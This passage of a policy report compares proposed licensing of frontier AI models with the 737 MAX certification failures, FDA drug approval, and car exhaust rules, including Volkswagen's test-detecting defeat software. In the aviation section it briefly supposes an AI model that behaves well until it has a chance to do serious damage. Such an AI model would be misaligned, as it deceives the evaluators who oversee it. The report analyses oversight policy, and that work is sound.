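Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. That rating allowed the failure to occur 10,000 times as often as a "catastrophic" rating would have. It also exempted MCAS from the ban on single failures,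 which applies only to catastrophic hazards.

The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, and federal guidelines assume they will respond within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not understand it well. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In its response to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing said it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by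 name and described it as new. That is compatible with an international review's conclusion that the information had reached disconnected groups at the FAA in fragments.

In October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA's emergency directive afterward did not mention MCAS. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. It cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, while the company's criminal fine in 2021 was about $244 million.

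The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But their procedures for adding new technology to an old design were inadequate, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. More software objectives would therefore probably not have helped. The critical mistake came earlier, when Boeing classified the hazard, and that classification determined how much scrutiny MCAS received.

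### Reform and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, said he would push the FAA to implement the law "without delay".

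The FAA did not issue new guidance until August 2024, partly to carry out the act's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general had also made 14 recommendations, and two were still open in June 2026. One of the two was to update the rule for certifying modified versions of existing aircraft, which Boeing had used to get the MAX certified.

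Congress also weakened one of the act's requirements. The act gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. When two further versions of the MAX, the aircraft that had prompted the requirement, were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

A separate failure followed in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped Boeing's production of the MAX, a sanction less drastic than grounding but much harder to absorb than a fine.

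### Traffic grew, but designs changed slowly

Aviation shows that an industry can grow enormously under strict rules. How much of the improvement in safety came from certification is harder to say. If the British were right that systems caused only a tenth of severe accidents, even perfect systems would have prevented no more than that tenth. Rushby attributes the most significant recent improvement to software that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, a kind of accident that once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

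Passenger numbers are also the wrong measure of development. Passengers are like people using existing AI models, while a new model is like a new aircraft. Certifying a new airliner typically takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified one takes three to five. The cost of certification is hard to separate from the billions of dollars a manufacturer spends on development, because the manufacturer would have to do much of the testing anyway.

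Modifying an old aircraft design is faster than creating a new one and can save airlines a lot of money on training. That gave Boeing a reason to produce a twelfth derivative of a 1960s aircraft. If a regulator examines new designs more closely than modified ones, manufacturers may keep modifying designs they ought to replace. AI developers could do the same if a modified model needed less testing than a new one.

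Makers of small aircraft are the most likely to complain that certification froze design. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna still sells a four-seater that it introduced in the 1950s. Under the old rules, a company might need special approval for a technology that the FAA had not anticipated. Builders of experimental kit aircraft, which do not need a type certificate, often adopted modern cockpit displays sooner.

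But certification probably did not cause most of the collapse in sales. Manufacturers had reached their 1978 peak under broadly the same system. Lawsuits over old aircraft became much more expensive in the following years, and Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986. It resumed production after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994, although the certification system had not fundamentally changed.

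The case that the rules held back design is stronger, and the FAA largely accepted it. In 2017 it replaced many of its detailed design standards for small aircraft with performance standards. Manufacturers can now show they comply by following technical standards that industry committees write and update. Shipments have risen since then but remain far below the 1978 peak. Companies had already designed some successful new aircraft under the old rules, so it is hard to tell how much the change has helped.

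### How well the comparison fits AI

Amodei sees frontier models, like aircraft, as essential to the economy but capable of killing large numbers of people if companies design them badly. He would let either a government agency or licensed private organizations test the models, and the government could block or reverse a release. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good argument for the power to reverse releases, since the FAA had already approved the aircraft and only the grounding kept it out of the air.

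Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and critics who suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture could point to that. But developing a large airliner costs so much that there would probably have been few manufacturers under almost any rules.

The biggest difference between aircraft and AI is how fast they change. Rushby credits the success of aviation standards partly to aircraft being similar to one another and to new generations arriving 10 or 20 years apart. This gives committees time to reach a consensus, and they took 20 years to replace DO-178B with DO-178C. Amodei says AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also says that when Anthropic gave itself fixed safety requirements, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest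 risks were not on the list.

Aircraft engineers also understand the physics of what they build. An AI regulator could not copy the one-in-a-billion calculation, because there is no historical rate of AI catastrophes to start from. Nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might fail catastrophically, so assuming there are at most 100 would be arbitrary. DO-178C would be hard to copy too. It relies on tracing code to written requirements, but developers train a model and then find out what it does, rather than writing its behavior line by line.

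The gradual accumulation of evidence that Rushby and colleagues describe would be easier to adopt. A new airliner enters service a few aircraft at a time, while a new AI model can reach millions of people on its first day. A regulator could require developers to release models to small groups first and expand access as evidence accumulated. This would work better for frequent, minor failures than for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. It would also not address dangers that arise inside the company before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

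Aviation authorities investigate accidents thoroughly and share the lessons, which inform future standards. Amodei's proposal that AI companies promptly report serious incidents would be a first step toward a similar system. But aviation learned from a long series of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Even then, the Lion Air investigation came too late to prevent the second MAX crash. Learning from accidents is a much worse strategy if the first AI accident could kill millions.

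National regulators also rely heavily on one another's work. The FAA and its European counterpart have aligned their definitions of hazards, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* aligns their guidance on software as far as practicable. This saves manufacturers from meeting a different standard in every market. This reliance can also spread a mistake. Boeing employees planned to give European regulators the same misleading description of MCAS that they gave the FAA. The safeguard was other countries' freedom to withdraw their approval, which they did before the United States did.

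## Approving new drugs

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a similar requirement for advanced AI models. Economists have spent more than fifty years measuring the benefits and harms of requiring drug approval, so drugs offer better evidence for this report than reactors or aircraft do.

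### How the rules became stricter

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 180 days. Companies did not have to prove that a drug worked or tell the FDA that they were testing it on people.

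Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the hearings would have led to a law without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies born to European women who had taken it. The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm came to light, so the drug never went on sale in the United States, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

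The 1962 amendments also required companies to prove that a drug was effective. They gave the FDA control over human trials and barred companies from selling a drug until the agency actively approved it.

These rules might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think the rules would not have. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so it might well have passed a test of effectiveness. Congress had used a safety scandal to pass a law designed mainly for a different problem, and the same could easily happen after an AI accident.

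### From animal tests to approval

The burden of proof is on the company at every stage:

1. The company tests the drug on animals.
2. It sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug on people. It can start about a month later unless the FDA finds the plan unsafe.
3. In Phase I trials, a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study side effects and doses. Phase II trials look for signs that it helps patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, with chance deciding who gets which.
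4. The company submits its results, proposed label and manufacturing methods. A doctor, a pharmacologist and a chemist at the FDA review them, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

Before 1962, a new drug took about two years on average to get from the first human tests to approval. Human trials alone now typically take five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never reach the market, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites an estimate of about $48 million for the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that decides whether a drug gets approved.

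Even after all that, many applications fail. Of those submitted from 1987 to 1992, 44% had not won approval by May 1995, according to Senate committee testimony by an official at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (Hamilton, 1996).

The FDA regulates both the development and the release of drugs. Companies can test a drug on people unless the agency objects, but they can't sell it until the agency approves it. Congress could do the same for AI by requiring developers to give notice before risky internal tests, like the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and to get approval before release.

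### Two errors and unequal blame

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug or by holding back a good one. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Larger trials can reduce both, but they take longer, and patients go without a good drug in the meantime.

Regulators have usually received more blame for bad approvals than for delays. People harmed by a drug can be identified, and newspapers write about them, while those who die waiting for one are in what FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls an "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA quoted by Econlib, said that Congress had held more hearings criticizing approvals than the agency could count. Officials told GAO for its report *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) that hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made reviewers cautious and led them to demand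 more detail from companies. European regulators told GAO that their parliaments rarely questioned them directly.

But regulators can also face pressure to approve. By 1980, FDA officials thought Congress had begun to favor approving more drugs. The Epilepsy Foundation of America had also pushed the agency to get one manufacturer to apply for approval of an epilepsy drug. An AI regulator might face more pressure to approve than to refuse, because the companies that lose money from a delay are rich and well organized.

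### A threshold for each disease

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck if the patients who take it happen to do better than those who don't. Trial designers conventionally limit the chance of this to 2.5%, whether the disease is mild or fatal.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead calculated the limit that would minimize expected harm for each disease. Their method appears in detail in an earlier paper of the same name by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). They assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. The expected harm is then:

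½ × [*N* *c*₁ *α* + *N* *c*₂ *β* + *n* (*c*₁ + *γ* *N* *c*₂)]

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number of patients in each half of the trial. The first term is the harm from approving a useless drug, where *α* is the chance that it passes and *c*₁ is the harm its side effects do to each patient. The second is the harm from rejecting a good drug, where *β* is the chance that it fails and *c*₂ is the harm the disease does to each patient. The last term covers harm during the trial, when patients either take a useless drug or wait for a good one. The researchers set *γ* at 0.00004, so waiting for a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does 4% as much harm as never approving the drug.

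They estimated *c*₂ from national data on deaths and disability, on a scale where 1 means death. They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. These are some of the results from the 2015 version:

| Disease | Harm per patient (*c*₂) | Best limit on *α* | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
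| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For someone with pancreatic cancer, taking a useless drug is much less harmful than missing a good one, so the best trial is smaller and easier to pass. The conventional limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too loose for the other five. The 2019 version puts the best limit at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

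The study's finding that the FDA is too strict about deadly diseases is more convincing than its finding that the agency is too loose about milder ones. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. That standard is far stricter than the limit the study found best for any disease it covered.

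A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes half of all drugs work, whatever the limit. But the limit affects which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $200 million, the figure used in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. At a 2.5% limit, testing a drug the company knows is useless pays off only if approval would bring in more than $8 billion. At 27.9%, that threshold falls to about $720 million. A looser limit would therefore attract more useless drugs, so the best limit for pancreatic cancer is probably somewhat below 27.9%. The same reasoning suggests loosening the limit mainly for less profitable drugs, as that paper proposes.

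### Fewer new drugs after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the drop was due to the 1962 law, Peltzman built a model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the entire decline to the law.

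He also found that the law saved consumers money they would have wasted on ineffective drugs, but that they lost much more from missing out on effective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's model is based on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that fall to weaker demand and predicts a recovery. Critics have suggested that companies were instead running out of easy discoveries, in which case the number might not have recovered even without the law.

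Britain is a useful comparison because its companies faced the same scientific limits but looser rules. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. For those later years, Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66%. He argued that the British comparison understates the effect, because American rules also discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States. The law probably caused most of the decline, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that it caused all of it.

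His figure for consumers' losses is less reliable because it leaves out the law's effects on drug safety. Preventing one disaster on the scale of thalidomide might have outweighed a good deal of lost innovation. Drug development slowed greatly but did not stall, and companies still introduced about 16 new drugs a year.

### The drug lag

Some drugs reached American patients years after they reached patients elsewhere, a delay known as the drug lag. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag*, a later study covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain got 114 drugs first and the United States 41. Britain's lead averaged 3.2 years for heart drugs and 2.9 years for cancer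 drugs, but less than a year for drugs against infections.

GAO studied 14 important drugs and found that 13 were available in another country before the United States. Propranolol, a major advance in treating high blood pressure, reached British patients more than seven years earlier. Britain's speed also led to more harm from toxic drugs than in the United States, partly because Britain had more new drugs on sale.

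The FDA's reviews caused only part of this lag. They took 20 months on average for drugs submitted in 1975 and approved by May 1979, including three months when the agency was waiting for the company. That was far over the law's normal limit of 180 days, but too short to explain a gap of seven years. The longer trials required by the 1962 law account for some of the rest, and so do companies' own decisions. Sodium valproate, the epilepsy drug that the Epilepsy Foundation campaigned for, reached Swiss patients about six years before American patients, and its manufacturer had to be pushed to apply for approval in the United States.

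The gap in review times later closed. Hamilton reported that the average time to approval fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. In 1994 the median approval for a new kind of drug took 18 months in the United States, compared with 30 months in Britain over a similar period. Applications from the most experienced companies got through about four months faster than others, and critics of AI licensing might expect large developers to have the same advantage.

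### User fees and review deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to act on applications by a deadline, which eventually became six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and ten months for most others. The fees paid for more reviewers, and by 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

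Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under this law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Assuming that the law was to blame for every withdrawal and that these drugs had helped nobody, they put the loss at no more than 56,000 years of life, less than half the lowest estimate of the benefit.

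Two things could narrow that gap. Reviews were already getting faster before the fees took full effect, so the law may explain only part of the speedup. The estimate of harm also covers only withdrawn drugs, but a rushed review can also cause harm if, for example, it leads to approval of too high a dose or misses a dangerous interaction with another drug.

In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five safety warnings but said the FDA's own records had errors too. His corrected figures showed severe problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News'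 *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections could change the result considerably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern in a longer run of data. They argued that a missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished, while a poor decision may take years to show up, if it ever does. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 study contained clear errors and ignored other differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those differences, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was disinterested.

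Cohen and colleagues avoided this argument by studying informal deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in these year-end rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the type of disease and the drug's novelty. They estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many people benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they did not conclude that slower reviews would have been better overall.

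Hurrying probably leads to worse decisions, though the original evidence for this was fragile. But deadlines aren't necessarily a mistake. The 1992 law combined them with money for more staff, which makes it possible to review drugs faster and just as carefully.

### Accelerated approval and emergency authorization

The FDA can also relax its demands when patients have more to lose by waiting. Under accelerated approval, it approves a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as tumor shrinkage, that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that they do. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA's descriptions of its faster programs do not mention a looser statistical limit. Patients get drugs earlier because the agency accepts a different kind of evidence or reviews it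 faster.

Many confirmatory trials have run late, and the drugs usually stay on sale in the meantime. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The condition is sensible because a company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales.

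Drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to later receive the FDA's most serious warning, according to a figure cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Some of that difference may come from the drugs themselves, since treatments for severe diseases are often more toxic.

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product if it may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the manufacturer applied. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the faster approval of vaccines that year had "unprecedented net benefits". The FDA also authorized hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorization in June, once trials suggested it didn't work. The vaccine had already been tested in a trial with tens of thousands of participants,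 while there was very little evidence for hydroxychloroquine when it was authorized.

### When a month's delay is worthwhile for an AI model

The same kind of calculation can show when it makes sense to hold back an AI model. Suppose a regulator is considering a one-month review, about as long as the 30-day US review of frontier models. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model a month earlier, *L* the damage from a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that the review would prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe without the review, then waiting is worthwhile when:

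*p* > *B* / (*s* × *L*)

Say that an earlier release is worth $1 billion to society, a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, which is in the range that Amodei fears, and the review has a 50% chance of preventing it. Waiting is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 250. These inputs are only illustrative, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Scenario | *B* | *L* | *s* | Waiting is worthwhile above |
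|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | $500 billion | 50% | 1 in 250 |
| More useful model | $10 billion | $500 billion | 50% | 1 in 25 |
| Three-month review | $3 billion | $500 billion | 50% | 1 in 83 |
| Less effective review | $1 billion | $500 billion | 5% | 1 in 25 |
| Ten million deaths | $1 billion | $100 trillion | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |

The last row values each life at $10 million. At $885,000, the low-end figure that Cohen and colleagues use, the answer would be about 1 in 4,400.

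The benefit of an earlier release is smaller than the model's total value, because people can use existing models while they wait. It could still be large if the new model would speed up medical research, since a month's delay might then lead to deaths, as the drug lag did. A review might be very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, either because a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway or because the tests can't detect the danger and waiting alone would prevent almost nothing.

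Regulators could also make better use of the same amount of delay by varying how long they review each model. GAO complained in 1980 that important drugs often took as long to approve as trivial ones, and the FDA now reviews the most promising drugs faster. For AI, it would make sense to clear models with limited abilities quickly and spend longer on those that might help someone build a weapon.

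The probability of catastrophe is the hardest input to estimate because there is no past rate to use. The calculation is still useful for testing whether people's views are consistent. Someone who accepts the inputs in the first row should support the review even if they think the chance of catastrophe is only 1%.

The size of the damage also depends on whether anyone can reverse a release. When the FDA withdraws a drug, patients stop taking it and most of the harm ends. A developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, if it notices the problem in time. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so approving it early and checking later would be much riskier than doing the same for a drug.

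## Limits on car exhaust

At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and gave carmakers about four years to cut two major pollutants by 90%, which no car then on sale could do. This is the best-known American example of a technology-forcing standard. Carmakers met the final limits five or six years late, after Congress had loosened one of them. But they developed the technology, and the government never stopped them from making cars.

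### Choosing the 90% target

Under federal laws passed in 1965 and 1967, officials could set exhaust limits only as strict as existing technology allowed. This gave carmakers a reason not to invent better pollution controls, since a new device might lead to a stricter limit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

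Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the subcommittee that drafted the 1970 law, decided that Congress should determine what public health required and leave the engineering to the industry. Federal scientists had calculated the necessary cuts from the air quality in badly polluted cities. If a city has ten times the safe level of carbon monoxide and nearly all of it comes from cars, cars have to emit 90% less of it.

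The Nixon administration wanted to reach its goal for car exhaust by 1980. Daniels and colleagues' *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (2020) credits Senator Thomas Eagleton with pushing for 1975 instead. Eagleton didn't claim to know that companies could meet the date, and he admitted that Congress might change it within a few years. He thought that without a deadline the work would drag on into the 1990s.

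Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Some people in the industry were more confident in private. During one tense meeting, a technical expert from General Motors (GM) told a Senate lawyer in the restroom, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." The lawyer recalled this decades later, and it is weak evidence that GM had a solution. But people also sent the subcommittee internal documents that undercut the companies' public statements.

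### The International Harvester ruling

Congress let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available, and a suspension was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences would study the technology independently.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA refused. It had data on 500 test cars, only one of which had met the limits. Cars had to comply for 50,000 miles, but nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system that far. The EPA therefore predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor".

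One Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA multiplied this by 0.67, assuming that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged, partly because owners would replace a worn-out part. The result was 0.18 grams, within the limit of 0.41. The academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would have put the same car over the limit, at 0.68 grams.

The companies challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, and partly won in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The court held that once companies had produced test results showing that they could not comply, the EPA had to show that its more optimistic prediction was reliable. The court did not order a suspension.

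They considered which mistake would be worse. Cars built in 1974 already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, so another year at that level would do little harm. Wrongly refusing a suspension could damage an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

An EPA official had argued the opposite. If the agency refused to suspend the limits and turned out to be wrong, it could relax them later, but if it granted an unnecessary suspension, it probably couldn't take it back. The judges replied that relaxing the limits at the last minute would hurt whichever company had made the most progress. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM, and the controls made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. If the EPA relaxed the limits to rescue GM, Ford would be left selling worse cars because it had complied.

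### Postponements and catalytic converters

In April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension but imposed interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Carmakers would need catalytic converters to meet the California limits, so they could try the new technology in one state before relying on it everywhere. More postponements followed. The White House (1975) asked Congress to keep the interim limits until 1981, citing fuel economy and possible health risks from the converters themselves. Congress settled the schedule in August 1977, when companies were about to build 1978 models that they could not otherwise have sold legally.

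| Model year | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76, under the original law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 from 1976 |
| 1975–76, actual limits | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Most 1975 models had catalytic converters. Exhaust flows over a thin coating of metals such as platinum, which helps oxygen turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also required gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline. The three-way catalyst, which became common around 1981, also breaks down nitrogen oxides. It works only when the engine burns almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel, so carmakers had to add an oxygen sensor and electronic controls.

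*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) cites an EPA estimate that the 90% reduction cost about $746 per car. Drivers had also put up with engines that stalled and hesitated. Fuel economy improved in 1975, though the academy had predicted that that year's systems could increase fuel use. Because the converter cleaned up the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again.

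By about 2000, new cars emitted at least 95% less of each of the three pollutants than uncontrolled cars. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026) puts the improvement since 1970 at 99%. These figures are per car, and total emissions fell by less because Americans drove more.

### Why carmakers took the threat seriously

A company needed an EPA certificate before it could sell a new model. The fine for selling without one was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost, so no company could treat it as a business expense. But the D.C. Circuit judges wrote that the power to shut down the industry would "undoubtedly never be exercised", and Muskie himself had said that Congress would step in first.

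The interim limits were more credible. Ford had told the EPA that it could roughly halve the emissions allowed in 1974, so the agency could enforce a limit near that level without shutting down the industry. Companies could reasonably expect to win more time, but not to escape regulation.

Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, quotes a summary of earlier research by David Gerard and Lester Lave, who found that GM and Ford invested heavily. They suggested that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted the government would enforce the law.

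Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies were involved. The Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install them in 1969, but they did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compared the two histories and attributed the difference to politics and the way regulators carried out each policy, rather than to airbags being more costly or complex. Congress had written the exhaust limits into law, while the department could revise its own airbag rule and did so repeatedly under pressure. This is probably one reason for the difference, though two cases can't show how much it mattered.

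### Patents and the Porter hypothesis

Lee and his co-authors studied whether the rules led to more invention. They searched US patents by keyword and category and found 2,098 on car emission controls that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the equipment on each car, then tested whether patenting rose with strictness, controlling for the total number of car patents.

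Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and again in 1990–93, after Congress tightened the limits further. The link was stronger in the first period, when the required cuts were larger, and it held for both carmakers and their suppliers. In between, patenting fell below 50 a year. Companies seem to have put less effort into new technology once they knew how to comply, which suggests that a regulator who wants steady progress has to keep raising the standard.

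The timing fits the history well, but the statistics are weaker than they look. The researchers assumed that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, which left very little variation in cost to explain the first burst of patents. They also had no comparable group of carmakers that did not face the rules.

The study partly tested the Porter hypothesis, named after the Harvard business professor Michael Porter. He argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can spur innovation, and that the resulting savings or new sales can exceed the cost of complying. Managers often stick to familiar routines, so a new rule may lead them to notice improvements they had overlooked. Many economists doubt this, because companies already have a strong incentive to look for profitable improvements.

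Lee and his colleagues found that six leading American companies became more inventive relative to foreign ones, but only in the early 1970s. They could not tell whether the companies had diverted money from other research. Their results support the idea that rules can increase a particular kind of innovation, but not the idea that they make companies richer.

Other research has found similar results. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) reviewed the evidence and reported that economists had generally not found that rules leave companies better off. Studies that follow companies for longer often find savings, though these may not cover the full cost. Porter's own evidence included striking successes, such as a manufacturer that replaced its solvents with safer water-based coatings, but examples of success can't show how often rules pay for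 themselves.

Hart lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, including competition, credible enforcement and at least one promising technical route. California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars lacked a promising technical route. Carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price, and they spent a decade lobbying and suing until the state scaled the mandate back. Lee and his co-authors count the mandate as a success because it led companies to work on a radically different kind of car. Electric cars eventually sold well, but long after the original deadlines.

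### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Regulators have to test every car model the same way to compare them fairly. In the main US test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for about 11 miles, while instruments collect the exhaust. The pattern is public, so a manufacturer can design a car to do well on the test.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only when these readings matched an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed such software in about 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

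The discovery came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, expecting to show that American diesels were clean. In 2014, the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

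Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update that did not fix them. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per American car. A separate settlement cost it up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars.

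Regulators should have been more suspicious, since makers of truck engines had settled similar accusations in 1998. Hart blames weak enforcement, which can make it more profitable to invent ways around a rule than ways to comply. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017.

### Where technology forcing could work for AI

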